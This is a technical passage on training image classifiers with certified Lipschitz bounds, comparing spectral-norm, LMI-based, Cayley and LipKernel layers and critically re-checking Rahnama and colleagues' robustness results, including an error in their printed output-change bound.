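Power iteration estimates the spectral norm by searching for the vector that W stretches most. It multiplies a starting vector by W, then by the transpose Wᵀ, and repeats.

The matrix W = [2, 1 ; 1, 2] stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3 and the direction (1, −1) by 1, so its spectral norm is 3. Starting from x = (1, 0), Wx = (2, 1), and the length of this vector, √5 ≈ 2.24, is the first estimate of the norm. Multiplying (2, 1) by Wᵀ gives (5, 4). W maps (5, 4) to (14, 13), which is 2.98 times as long, so the second estimate is 2.98. The next round starts from (41, 40) and gives 2.9998.

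The method works because the starting vector contains equal parts of the two directions. Each round multiplies the first part by 3² = 9 and the second by 1, so the vector soon points almost exactly along (1, 1). Convergence is slower when the second-largest stretch is close to the largest.

Each estimate is the amount by which the matrix stretches one vector, so it can't exceed the norm, which is the maximum stretch. An estimate that hasn't converged is too low, sometimes by a lot. In exact arithmetic, an iteration that starts from (1, −1) returns 1 in every round, a third of the true norm. A random starting vector makes this very unlikely, but smaller errors also matter because they multiply across layers. If the true norm is 5 per cent above the estimate in each of ten layers, the product of the norms is 63 per cent above its estimate. A certified radius is inversely proportional to the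 bound on gain, so the error would overstate the protection.

Training programs commonly run only one or a few rounds per update and reuse the last vector, since the weights change little between updates. The resulting estimate is accurate enough to guide the weight updates, but a certificate needs an upper bound computed from the final weights. One such bound is the fourth root of the sum of the diagonal entries of (WᵀW)². That sum equals the sum of the fourth powers of all the stretches, so its fourth root can't be below the largest stretch. In the example, the bound is (81 + 1)^¼ ≈ 3.009, and higher powers with matching roots give closer bounds.

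For a convolutional layer, the program can multiply by W by applying the convolution, and by Wᵀ by applying its transpose, without building the large matrix. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) gives an efficient method for convolutions with any stride and padding. Rahnama and colleagues cite it for the use of power iteration.

### Penalty, rescaling or projection

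The program can use its estimate of the norm in several ways. The mildest is to add a penalty to the loss, such as μ times the square of the excess ‖W‖ − β. This takes little extra computation, because power iteration also supplies the gradient of the norm, which is pqᵀ, where q is the unit vector it has found and p is Wq scaled to length 1. But a penalty only discourages large norms, so the trained network can still exceed the limit if doing so lowers the rest of the loss enough.

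Rescaling enforces the limit β, up to the error in the estimated norm. Whenever the norm is above β, the program multiplies the matrix by β/‖W‖. This shrinks all directions, including those that were within the limit. With β = 2, the example matrix with stretches 3 and 1 becomes one with stretches 2 and 0.67. Projection lowers only the stretches above the limit, leaving 2 and 1, and gives the closest matrix within the limit. However, it requires a full singular value decomposition, which takes far more computation than a few rounds of power iteration.

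Farnia and colleagues combine spectral normalisation, a form of rescaling, with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has perturbed. Adversarially trained networks often do much better on perturbed training images than on perturbed test images. Their bound on this gap contains the product of the squared spectral norms. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, normalisation raised test accuracy under three attacks by 9, 11 and 4 percentage points, with perturbations of length 2.44 in the first two. They use the norms to improve performance on new images but don't derive a certificate for any individual image.

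### One limit per layer, or one for all

Rahnama and colleagues regard setting a separate limit for each layer as a main advantage of their method. They say that earlier work, including that of Farnia and colleagues, restricted the network too much by using the same limit for every layer.

In a ReLU or leaky ReLU network, however, separate limits don't allow any more functions. The rescaling from the section on stacked layers can shift norm from one layer to another without changing what the network computes, so only the product of the limits matters. For the digit classifier, the limits 1.76, 2.46 and 1.01 permit the same functions as a uniform limit of 1.64, their geometric mean. Separate limits may still affect training, because rescaling the layers changes the relative size of their gradients.

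The CIFAR-10 comparison includes three AlexNets with separate limits for each layer and three with uniform limits of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0. The separate limits multiply to 22.0, 22.2 and 22.1. If every step between the layers scales with its input, as ReLU and pooling do, these three networks can represent practically the same functions, and the matching uniform limit is 1.86. The uniform limits tested multiply to 1, 10.5 and 32. The experiment therefore changes both the total permitted gain and its distribution over the layers, so it can't isolate the effect of the distribution.

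Limiting every layer's gain to 1 is practical because the product of the limits is 1 at any depth. Brau and colleagues describe composing layers of gain at most 1 as by far the most common design in the literature in 2026. However, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* that the true gain of such a layer can be below 1, so a deep stack may shrink differences between inputs more than the designer intended.

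### An LMI as a training constraint

The chained LMI from the section on stacked layers takes account of how the layers fit together, so it admits networks that the norm product excludes. Each ReLU layer has to satisfy

[ Λ − Xₗ, −½ΛWₗ ; −½WₗᵀΛ, Xₗ₋₁ ] ⪰ 0.

For a trained network, the weights are known and the condition is linear in the unknowns Λ, Xₗ and Xₗ₋₁. During training the weights are also unknown, so the product ΛWₗ makes the condition nonlinear.

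Alternating optimisation avoids the product of weights and multipliers by fixing one of them at a time. With the multipliers in Λ fixed, the condition is linear in the weights. The algorithm takes some gradient steps on the loss, then solves a semidefinite program for the nearest weights that satisfy the LMI. Next, it fixes the weights and solves for better multipliers. The weights still satisfy the LMI after each repetition of these two stages, though the result may depend on the starting point.

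A barrier term keeps the weights admissible without projecting them. The program adds −μ log det M to the loss, where M is the matrix above, det M is its determinant and μ is a small positive number. For a single ReLU neuron with weight w, a gain limit of 1 and a multiplier of 2, the matrix is [1, −w ; −w, 1] and its determinant is 1 − w². The value of −log(1 − w²) is 1.7 at w = 0.9, 3.9 at 0.99 and 6.2 at 0.999, and grows without bound as w approaches 1. Training has to start from admissible weights, and the program must check each step and shorten any that would make the weights inadmissible.

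Both methods require a lot of computation. The gradient of the barrier contains the inverse of M, and computing that inverse at every update takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of rows. Pauli and colleagues, some of whom helped develop two earlier methods, attribute those methods' high overhead to projections and barrier calculations. Fazlyab and colleagues consider the LMI challenging to enforce during training, even for small networks. They add that methods exploiting its many empty blocks still don't scale well enough for training.

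The problem is worst for convolutions written out as full matrices. The layer from the second section, which maps a colour image to 64 feature maps, gave an LMI with 68,608 rows. Storing that matrix in double precision takes 38 gigabytes. Pauli and colleagues use a more compact description whose size depends on the filter size and the number of channels, but not on the image size. With 3-by-3 filters, their LMI for the same layer has 201 rows.

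### Layers that satisfy a bound for any parameter values

A direct parameterisation removes the constraint from training. A formula converts parameters that can take any value into weights that satisfy the bound. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore adjust the parameters, and the bound holds after each update.

The simplest target is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. The Cayley transform produces one from any square matrix Y. Let A = Y − Yᵀ, so that Aᵀ = −A, and set

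Q = (I + A)⁻¹(I − A).

The inverse exists because xᵀAx = 0 for every x. It follows that xᵀ(I + A)x = ‖x‖², so I + A sends no nonzero vector to zero. To see that Q is orthogonal, multiply out

QᵀQ = (I + A)(I − A)⁻¹(I + A)⁻¹(I − A).

All four factors are built from A alone, so their order doesn't matter and their product is I. In two dimensions, A has a single free number t, and Q is a rotation by twice the angle whose tangent is t. Setting t = 1 gives a quarter turn. A half turn would need an infinite t, and no t gives a reflection.

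Most layers don't have equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Pauli and colleagues use an extended version of the transform with a second free matrix Z, which may be rectangular. With M = Y − Yᵀ + ZᵀZ, they define

U = (I + M)⁻¹(I − M) and V = 2Z(I + M)⁻¹.

The matrices U and V satisfy UᵀU + VᵀV = I. The proof uses M + Mᵀ = 2ZᵀZ to rewrite (I − M)ᵀ(I − M) + 4ZᵀZ as (I + M)ᵀ(I + M). V therefore can't lengthen any vector, so a layer with weight matrix V or Vᵀ has gain at most 1.

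For convolutions, Trockman and Kolter apply the Cayley transform after a Fourier transform. If the filter wraps around at the edges of the image, the Fourier transform splits the convolution into one small matrix per spatial frequency, and the Cayley transform makes each matrix orthogonal. The resulting filter generally covers the whole image, even if the original filter was small.

Almost-orthogonal layers, or AOL, bound the norm without computing an inverse. From a free matrix W, the program computes WᵀW, adds up the absolute values in each row and divides each column of W by the square root of the corresponding sum. The sums form a diagonal matrix D for which D − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue, so the rescaled matrix has norm at most 1. For W = [2, 1 ; 1, 2], WᵀW is [5, 4 ; 4, 5] and both sums are 9, so the method divides W by 3, which is its exact norm. Unlike power iteration that has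 not converged, this calculation never leaves the norm above 1, though for other matrices it can shrink the weights more than necessary.

### Layers derived from the LMI

Orthogonal and almost-orthogonal layers each obey a gain limit of 1, so together they give only the norm-product bound. The extended Cayley transform can also generate layers that satisfy the chained LMI. Write the matrix from the previous layer as Xₗ₋₁ = Tₗ₋₁ᵀTₗ₋₁, and let Γ be a diagonal matrix of free nonzero numbers. Pauli and colleagues set

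Wₗ = √2 Γ⁻¹VᵀTₗ₋₁ and Tₗ = √2 UΓ,

and pass Tₗ on to the next layer. The first layer receives T₀ = L·I, where L is the gain limit that the designer has chosen for the network.

We can check the LMI by substituting Λ = 2Γ² into the recursion from the section on stacked layers, Xₗ = Λ − ¼ΛWₗXₗ₋₁⁻¹WₗᵀΛ. The last term becomes 2ΓVᵀVΓ, so Xₗ = 2Γ(I − VᵀV)Γ = 2ΓUᵀUΓ = TₗᵀTₗ. The layer therefore meets the LMI with no slack in this step. Wang and Manchester had proposed the same formula for dense layers and proved that it yields every dense layer that satisfies the LMI, so the parameterisation adds no restriction beyond the LMI.

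A network with one hidden neuron shows the benefit. Here U and V are the cosine and sine of an angle θ, the first weight is √2 L sin θ/γ, and the second is √2 vγ cos θ, where |v| is at most 1. A small γ can make the first weight as large as desired, but it shrinks the second by the same factor. Their product is vL sin 2θ, which never exceeds L in size.

With more neurons, a network's gain can also be lower than the product of its layers' norms. Pauli and colleagues fit half a period of the cosine with a network of two tanh neurons. Both of its weight matrices have norm √2, so the product is 2, but the LMI certifies a gain of at most 1. Calculated from the published weights, the output falls from 1.02 at zero to −0.03 at π/2, close to the cosine's fall from 1 to 0. In their version with both norms reduced to 1, the output falls only from 0.76 to 0.41.

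### LipKernel's convolutions

LipKernel, introduced by Pauli and colleagues, extends this construction to convolutions without using a Fourier transform. It treats the layer as a system that scans the image and stores recent pixels. For a row of pixels and a filter with three weights, the output at position i is K₀u[i] + K₁u[i−1] + K₂u[i−2], so the memory x holds the previous two pixels. Two fixed matrices shift the memory along, and the filter weights appear only in the formula for the output.

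Here dissipativity involves an actual stored quantity, ΔxᵀPΔx, where Δx is the difference between the memories for two images and P is a matrix with positive eigenvalues. The LMI ensures that at each position the stored quantity rises by no more than

ΔuᵀXₗ₋₁Δu − ΔyᵀXₗΔy.

The memory starts empty for both images, and the stored quantity can't be negative. Summing the inequality over all positions therefore shows that the weighted output change is no larger than the weighted input change, so the convolution can be treated like any other layer in the chain.

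The program first constructs P, whose inverse solves a Lyapunov equation. The solution is normally an infinite sum, but here the sum ends after a few terms because each pixel leaves the memory after a few shifts. The extended Cayley transform then gives the filter weights by the same formula as for a dense layer, with a factor that depends on P in place of Tₗ₋₁.

A layer that processes images needs one memory for each direction of the image. The equation for P has no general solution in two dimensions, but one memory evolves independently of the other. LipKernel can therefore solve first for the part of P that corresponds to that memory, and then for the rest. Most of the filter weights are free parameters, and the Cayley transform determines the remaining row. The construction allows zero padding, larger strides and pooling, but max pooling requires a diagonal Xₗ, which leaves less freedom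 to weigh directions differently.

After training, the program extracts an ordinary filter and runs the network like any other. Pauli and colleagues timed single layers with random weights on a notebook computer. LipKernel took from less than 1 to about 100 milliseconds. Sandwich layers (Wang and Manchester's LMI-based layers, which use the Fourier domain for convolutions) and the orthogonal layers of Trockman and Kolter took from about 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds, partly because they compute matrix inverses each time they run. Since the inverses depend only on the weights, a program could store them after training, which should narrow the gap.

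They report no training times, but counting operations gives a rough idea of the computation involved. For a 3 by 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels, LipKernel factorises matrices of up to 192 rows, which takes on the order of 10⁷ operations whatever the image size. A Fourier method on a 32 by 32 image inverts 544 matrices of 64 rows, which takes about 10⁸ operations. Applying the convolution to a batch of 100 images takes about 4 × 10⁹ multiplications. By this count, neither method should take up most of the training time, although graphics processors handle factorisations less efficiently than convolutions.

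The accuracy comparison uses MNIST digits and a network with two convolutional and two dense layers. Each accuracy is an average over three training runs of 20 epochs. Certified accuracy is measured at a radius of 108/255 ≈ 0.42, and accuracy under attack is measured against projected gradient descent with perturbations of length 2.

| Gain limit | Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
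|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Unconstrained | 99.0% | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| 1 | Orthogonal | 94.6% | 88.3% | 65.2% |
| 1 | Sandwich | 97.3% | 93.8% | 76.5% |
| 1 | LipKernel | 96.6% | 92.6% | 72.2% |
| 2 | Orthogonal | 97.7% | 91.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | Sandwich | 98.9% | 95.4% | 74.0% |
| 2 | LipKernel | 98.2% | 93.6% | 66.1% |
| 4 | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 88.6% | 56.0% |
| 4 | Sandwich | 99.3% | 93.6% | 63.3% |
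| 4 | LipKernel | 98.9% | 91.3% | 49.6% |

LipKernel has higher accuracy and certified accuracy than orthogonal layers at all three limits, but under attack its lead disappears at a limit of 2, and it is less accurate at 4. Sandwich layers do better than both in every comparison. In a second network with average pooling, LipKernel is 1 to 3 points more accurate than AOL on clean images. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 is about equal to AOL's at a limit of 1, but lower at 2 (77.8 against 80.4 per cent) and 4 (75.7 against 76.3 per cent).

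The bounds in the first network are fairly tight. Pauli and colleagues found pairs of inputs for which LipKernel's gain is 0.95, against a limit of 1. For the unconstrained network they found a gain of 222, which makes its 61.9 per cent accuracy under attack look suspicious. That accuracy falls only to 59.6 per cent when the perturbations grow to length 3. The attack probably misses many perturbations that would succeed, so this column isn't a fair comparison with the unconstrained network.

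### Why the loss has to reward margin

Certifying a prediction requires both a bound on the network's gain and a margin, which is the difference between the predicted class's score and the next-highest score. For a network with gain at most L, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 L times the length of the perturbation, so margin/(√2 L) is a certified radius. Brau and colleagues therefore divide the problem into building networks with a known bound on gain and training them to produce large margins.

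The margin and the gain mean little separately. Multiplying the last layer by 10 makes every margin and the gain ten times as large but leaves the radius unchanged. Yet cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, falls as correct margins grow, so without a gain limit, training can lower the loss by scaling up the scores of images the network already classifies correctly.

With a gain limit in place, cross-entropy rewards a larger radius, but how strongly depends on the limit. For two classes and margin m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). If the gain limit is 1, a radius of 0.5 needs a margin of 0.71, where the slope has size 0.33, so training keeps increasing the margin. If the limit is 10, the same radius needs a margin of 7.1, where the slope has size 0.0008 and training barely increases the margin further. This helps to explain why accuracy on clean images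 rises with the gain limit in the table, while certified accuracy is lower at 4 than at 2.

The hinge loss max(0, m₀ − m) penalizes any margin m below a target m₀. Its slope is constant until the margin reaches m₀, and setting m₀ = √2 Lε targets a certified radius of ε. Farnia and colleagues define a related margin loss as the share of inputs whose margin is at most a given value. This share changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they use it to evaluate networks and train them with a smooth loss instead.

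### Training on the certified radius itself

Fazlyab and colleagues put the radius into the loss. For an image of class y, let mᵢ be the lead of its score over that of class i, and let Lᵢ be an upper bound on the gain of this difference. The certified radius is the smallest of the ratios mᵢ/Lᵢ. They replace this minimum with a smooth approximation,

R = −(1/t) log Σ exp(−t mᵢ/Lᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other classes. Among K classes, R is below the true minimum by at most log(K − 1)/t, and never above it, so it is still a certified radius. For ten classes and t = 20, the difference is at most 0.11.

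The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty, applied only to correctly classified images, that decreases as the radius R grows. Minimizing the penalty both raises the margins and lowers the gains of the score differences, mostly for the rival class that limits R. Scaling up the last layer doesn't change R, so it doesn't reduce the penalty.

This works only if the program can compute a good bound Lᵢ at every update and differentiate it. The authors call their bound LipLT. It uses the same shift of the cone's centre as the feedback loops in the previous section. ReLU equals ½v plus a remainder whose slopes lie between −½ and ½. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives the bound

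½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖,

which is never above the norm product, because ‖W₂W₁‖ is at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. For the earlier example with W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2), the bound is ½ + 2 = 2.5, between the norm product of 4 and the true gain of 1.

For a network with n layers, LipLT requires computing on the order of n² matrix norms, while multiplying the layers' norms together requires only n. Fazlyab and colleagues run many of these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor, so the running time grows only in proportion to n. Their loss requires no attack during training, whereas adversarial training with a 20-step attack adds about 20 forward and backward passes through the network per update.

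LipLT gives a much tighter bound than the norm product. In their trained CIFAR-10 network, the average bound on a score difference is 93.5 with the norm product and 11.3 with LipLT. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the averages are 314 and 9.5. Bounding each difference directly also helps. Applying LipLT to the whole Tiny ImageNet network and multiplying by √2 instead gives 60.4, which would make the certified radii about a sixth as large.

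On MNIST, their network reached 63.4 per cent certified accuracy at radius 1.58, compared with 55.8 per cent for the best earlier method in their comparison. On CIFAR-10 it was only slightly ahead, with 64.2 per cent against 63.8 per cent at radius 36/255, and its accuracy on clean images was 74.8 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for ordinary training. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 18.0 per cent, which they call on par with the state of the art, although their table lists 23.4 per cent for another method.

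The amount of computation also grows with the number of classes, because each pair of classes needs its own bound. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. Fazlyab and colleagues name this growth as a limitation, along with the need to tune several settings by hand.

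## Did networks trained with Lyapunov bounds resist attacks?

The networks that Rahnama and colleagues trained with limits on their layers usually kept more of their accuracy under attack than networks without limits, and on CIFAR-10 the advantage grew with the size of the perturbation. These results are from 2020 and used the architectures and attacks of that time. They are fairly good evidence that limiting the layers' norms helps, but much weaker evidence for the theory used to derive the limits, and some of the paper's own numbers contradict that theory.

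The tests cover a three-layer network on MNIST digits, AlexNet on CIFAR-10 photographs, a small ResNet on SVHN house numbers and ResNet50 on ImageNet. All networks trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). Most of the results come from two attacks. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single step of length ε in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 100 steps of length 0.02ε and shortens the perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε.

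The perturbations have lengths from 0.1 to 0.4, or from 0.1 to 0.3 on MNIST, with pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5. These perturbations are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation of length 0.4 spread evenly over the image changes each number by about 0.007, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

### CIFAR-10

The table shows AlexNet's percentage accuracy under PGD. Each pair of indices stands for a network trained with the layer limits that the previous section's recipe assigns to that pair.

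| Network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1, adversarial training | 0.4, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 73.0 | 60.8 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 74.1 | 57.3 |
| δ = 0.85, ν = 0.29 | 74.3 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 41.5 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| δ = 0.90, ν = 0.27 | 73.1 | 67.2 | 59.1 | 50.4 | 73.7 | 64.3 |
| δ = 1.07, ν = 0.22 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 73.1 | 63.4 |

At length 0.1 the limits make almost no difference, and the most tightly limited network is a point below the unregularised one. At 0.4 the limited networks lead the unregularised one by 5 to 14 points. Adversarial training alone helps more than the limits alone, raising the unregularised network from 36.7 to 57.3 per cent. Adding the limits to adversarial training gains another 5 to 7 points, so the two methods partly complement each other.

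The results under FGM are similar. At an attack strength of 0.4, without adversarial training, the unregularised network is 42.4 per cent accurate and the networks trained with Lyapunov bounds are 46.9 to 53.9 per cent accurate. The hundred steps of PGD therefore lower each network's accuracy by only 3 to 6 points more than FGM does.

### One limit for all layers

The comparison of separate and uniform limits from the previous section uses six more AlexNets. The three with separate limits all reach 74 per cent accuracy on clean images and 52.0 to 52.3 per cent under PGD at 0.4. A uniform limit of 1.6 gives about the same accuracy under attack, 52.2 per cent, but only 68 per cent on clean images. A uniform limit of 2.0 gives 74 per cent on clean images but only 50.0 per cent under attack. A uniform limit of 1.0 is far too tight, with only 44 per cent on clean images, although the attack lowers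 accuracy by just 2 points.

The separate limits beat the best uniform limit with the same clean accuracy by about 2 points. But the networks also differ in the total gain that their limits permit, so it helps to order all ten AlexNets by that total, which is the product of the five layer limits. The products are calculated from the paper's settings, and the accuracies are under PGD attack for networks trained without adversarial training.

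| Limits | Product of the limits | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 in every layer | 1 | 43.7% | 41.9% |
| 1.6 in every layer | 10.5 | 66.5% | 52.2% |
| Separate, δ = 0.79, ν = 0.29 | 22.0 | 72.0% | 52.0% |
| Separate, δ = 0.90, ν = 0.27, comparison network | 22.1 | 72.1% | 52.2% |
| Separate, δ = 0.89, ν = 0.28 | 22.2 | 72.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate, δ = 1.07, ν = 0.22 | 26.5 | 72.0% | 51.0% |
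| Separate, δ = 0.90, ν = 0.27, main experiment | 29.3 | 73.1% | 50.4% |
| 2.0 in every layer | 32.0 | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Separate, δ = 0.85, ν = 0.29 | 81.5 | 74.3% | 41.5% |
| None | no limit | 73.0% | 36.7% |

Accuracy at 0.4 falls steadily as the product rises above about 22. The network with a limit of 2.0 in every layer follows this trend, with both its product and its accuracy between those of two networks with separate limits. Below 22, the limits start to reduce accuracy on clean images, so there is less accuracy for an attack to remove. A uniform limit of 1.86, which gives a product of 22, might well have matched the separate limits, but the experiment didn't test it.

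The sector indices are poor predictors of how the networks rank in accuracy under attack. By the paper's gain formula, √(1/δ² + 2ν/δ), the network with δ = 0.79 should be the most sensitive of the six with separate limits, at 1.53, and the one with δ = 1.07 the least, at 1.13. Yet under attack at 0.4, the network with δ = 0.79 is a point more accurate than the one with δ = 1.07. Two other networks have the same indices, δ = 0.90 and ν = 0.27, but different layer limits. Their accuracies differ by nearly 2 points, and the network with the smaller product of limits is the more accurate. Ten networks are a small sample, and the trained norms could be below their limits, but the product alone accounts for these results.

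### MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet

On MNIST, the limited networks keep 92.6 to 93.4 per cent accuracy under PGD with perturbations of length 0.3, compared with 90.1 per cent for the best network with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Accuracies under PGD and FGM differ by at most 0.1 points. The networks probably behave almost linearly over such short distances, so one step lowers accuracy about as much as a hundred. The MNIST results for these two attacks don't include a network without any regularisation, which would be the most useful comparison.

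On SVHN, the two limited networks keep 48.6 and 48.8 per cent at 0.4, compared with 43.1 per cent for the unregularised network and 45.5 per cent for the one with weight decay.

On ImageNet, Rahnama and colleagues report only FGM:

| Network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.95, ν = 0.26 | 61% | 51% | 44% | 38% |
| δ = 0.86, ν = 0.29 | 60% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| δ = 0.74, ν = 0.33 | 60% | 50% | 42% | 36% |
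| No regularisation | 57% | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Weight decay | 58% | 46% | 39% | 32% |

The lead over the unregularised network is 2 to 6 points and doesn't grow with the length of the perturbation. FGM takes a single step, so these accuracies are only an upper limit on accuracy under a stronger attack of the same length. On CIFAR-10, going from one step to a hundred lowered the accuracy of at least some networks by more than the 2 to 4 points that separate the networks here at 0.4. The paper's ImageNet settings list networks with δ = 0.89, 0.95 and 1.0, but only 0.95 appears among the results, so one can't tell which limits produced the two rows with other labels.

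### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed length. It looks for the shortest perturbation d that changes the prediction, by minimising

‖d‖² + c · g(d),

where g is the margin by which the correct class still leads, or zero once it no longer leads. The constant c sets how much a wrong answer is worth compared with a short perturbation. Because nothing caps the length, a search that works properly should fool almost any classifier on almost every image, and the informative result is how long the perturbations had to be. Rahnama and colleagues report accuracy instead.

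With an initial c of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.001 and 500 iterations, the limited AlexNets keep 30.2 to 33.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.5 per cent for the unregularised one. On MNIST, two of the limited networks keep 46.6 and 47.0 per cent, but the third keeps 37.5 per cent, slightly less than the unregularised network's 38.2 per cent. These percentages mainly reflect the images on which the search failed.

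The attack is more likely to fail when a network's scores are small, and norm limits tend to make them small. Suppose a perturbation of size d reduces the margin linearly to m − Gd. Minimising d² + c(m − Gd) gives d = cG/2, which removes the whole margin only if c is at least 2m/G². Dividing all the network's scores by ten divides both m and G by ten, so the same perturbation still fools the network, but the search needs a c ten times as large to find it. An attack that tries enough values of c avoids this problem, but the paper doesn't state how many values it tried.

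The other setting starts with c = 0, so the attack's objective does not reward misclassification and the best perturbation is zero. Standard implementations raise c by multiplying it by ten, so it stays at zero. The reported accuracies look like accuracies on clean images. For example, AlexNet with a limit of 1.0 in every layer scores 44.1 per cent, and its clean accuracy elsewhere in the paper is 44 per cent. The setting is useless as an attack, but its results suggest that the limited networks were more accurate even without one, scoring 74.0 to 78.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 against 71.7 for the unregularised network. If so, some of their lead under attack comes from classifying ordinary test images better.

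### The bound that was "never violated"

Besides accuracy, Rahnama and colleagues measured how far PGD moved the output of the MNIST networks, and compared the mean change with a theoretical limit that they call the Lyapunov bound. They state that their bounds "are never violated" and describe them as empirically tight. The bound comes from their second corollary, which applies to the whole network:

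‖Δₙ‖² ≤ (1/δ² + 2ν/δ) ε².

Here Δₙ is the change in the output and ε is the length of the perturbation. For δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, the factor in brackets is 1.262 + 0.629 = 1.892. At ε = 0.1 the right side is 1.892 × 0.01 = 0.0189, and the limit on the output change is its square root, 0.138. The paper gives 0.435, which is the square root of 1.892 × 0.1, so the calculation evidently used ε where the corollary has ε².

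For δ = 0.95 and ν = 0.26, the factor is 1.108 + 0.547 = 1.655. At ε = 0.1, the corollary multiplies this factor by ε² and gives a bound of √0.01655 = 0.129. The printed bound is 0.407, or √0.1655, which matches using ε in place of ε². The same substitution reproduces every printed bound to within about 0.002. The last column below is calculated from the paper's indices.

| δ, ν | ε | Mean output change | Bound as printed | Bound from the corollary |
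|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89, 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.435 | 0.138 |
| 0.89, 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.275 |
| 0.89, 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.413 |
| 0.95, 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.129 |
| 0.95, 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.406 | 0.576 | 0.257 |
| 0.95, 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.610 | 0.706 | 0.386 |
| 1.1, 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.352 | 0.111 |
| 1.1, 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.340 | 0.497 | 0.221 |
| 1.1, 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.511 | 0.609 | 0.332 |

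The measured change exceeds the corollary's bound in all nine cases, by more than half. These are means, and the bound is supposed to hold for every single image, so many individual images must violate it. (Even a mean below the bound would not have shown that no image violates it.)

In this table, ε is probably a length rather than a squared length. The output changes grow in proportion to ε, from 0.244 to 0.490 to 0.736, as expected if ε is a length and the network is nearly linear over such short distances. The paper's introduction also states the bound in the correct form, as a constant times ε.

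Rahnama and colleagues observe that the output changes get closer to the bounds as ε grows. The mistake also explains this apparent tightness, because the printed bound grows only with the square root of ε, while the changes grow with ε itself. For the first network, the two would cross at about ε = 0.315, just beyond the end of the table. At 0.4, a length that the CIFAR-10 experiments include, the output change would be about 0.98 if the trend continued, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.87.

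All of these figures come from the preprint. A bibliographic record of the conference version by Rahnama and colleagues lists no erratum. The corollary also contains the sign error discussed in the section on single layers, and correcting that too would lower the first bound from 0.138 to 0.080.

None of this is surprising in light of the failures in the proofs, because the training never ensured that the networks had the indices in their labels. The ordinary norm product does hold. It caps the first network's gain at 6.1, so a perturbation of 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.61. (If the limit applies to squared norms, the figure is 0.25, still just above the measured mean.)

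The limits also made the output move less. A perturbation of 0.1 moved the output of the unregularised network by 1.233, five to seven times as far as in the networks with limits. But a smaller movement does not by itself show that a network is more robust, since scaling down the last layer would have the same effect.

### How demanding were the tests?

Several baselines failed to train. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet without limits scores 10.0 per cent at every attack strength after adversarial training with FGM, and so does AlexNet with weight decay after adversarial training with PGD. On MNIST, two networks with weight decay score 11.3 per cent at every strength. A network that gives every image the same label gets exactly 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, and about 11.3 per cent on MNIST if that label is "1", the most common digit in the test set. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that weight decay cannot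 benefit from adversarial training, but these results show only that training collapsed.

Weight decay did badly on CIFAR-10 even without adversarial training, with 40.9 per cent at 0.1. The penalty may have been too strong, since the smallest of the three values tried (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) worked best. Farnia and colleagues used 0.0005 for AlexNet, and their network with weight decay reached 55 per cent on validation images under PGD. The comparison between limited and unregularised networks is more informative than any comparison with weight decay.

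The paper also claims a large lead over Farnia and colleagues. It reports at least 73 per cent accuracy for its own networks at ε = 0.1 and credits Farnia's adversarially trained AlexNet with 62 per cent. But the 62 per cent was measured against perturbations of length 2.44, found in 15 steps. The two lengths are also on different scales. Farnia's 2.44 is 5 per cent of the average image length in that data, so the average is about 49, whereas no CIFAR-10 image with pixels between −0.5 and 0.5 can be longer than 27.7. If a typical pixel is a quarter of the full range from mid-grey, an image has a length of about 14, so 0.1 is 0.7 per cent of the image's length and 0.4 is 2.9 per cent. Relative to image length, Farnia's attack was therefore roughly seven times as large as the one in the comparison, and larger than any in the paper. At 0.4, the limited networks are 63 to 64 per cent accurate,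 about the same as Farnia's network under the larger attack.

PGD with 100 steps is a reasonable attack, and it found more errors than FGM, as it should. The paper doesn't mention random restarts, which repeat the attack from other starting points, and it doesn't increase the size of the perturbations until accuracy reaches zero, which would reveal an attack that gets stuck. Even if the attack was weak, it may not have favoured the limited networks. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which can round to zero in single-precision arithmetic once the margin passes about 17. Networks without limits are more likely to have such large margins, so a better attack might have lowered their accuracy more.

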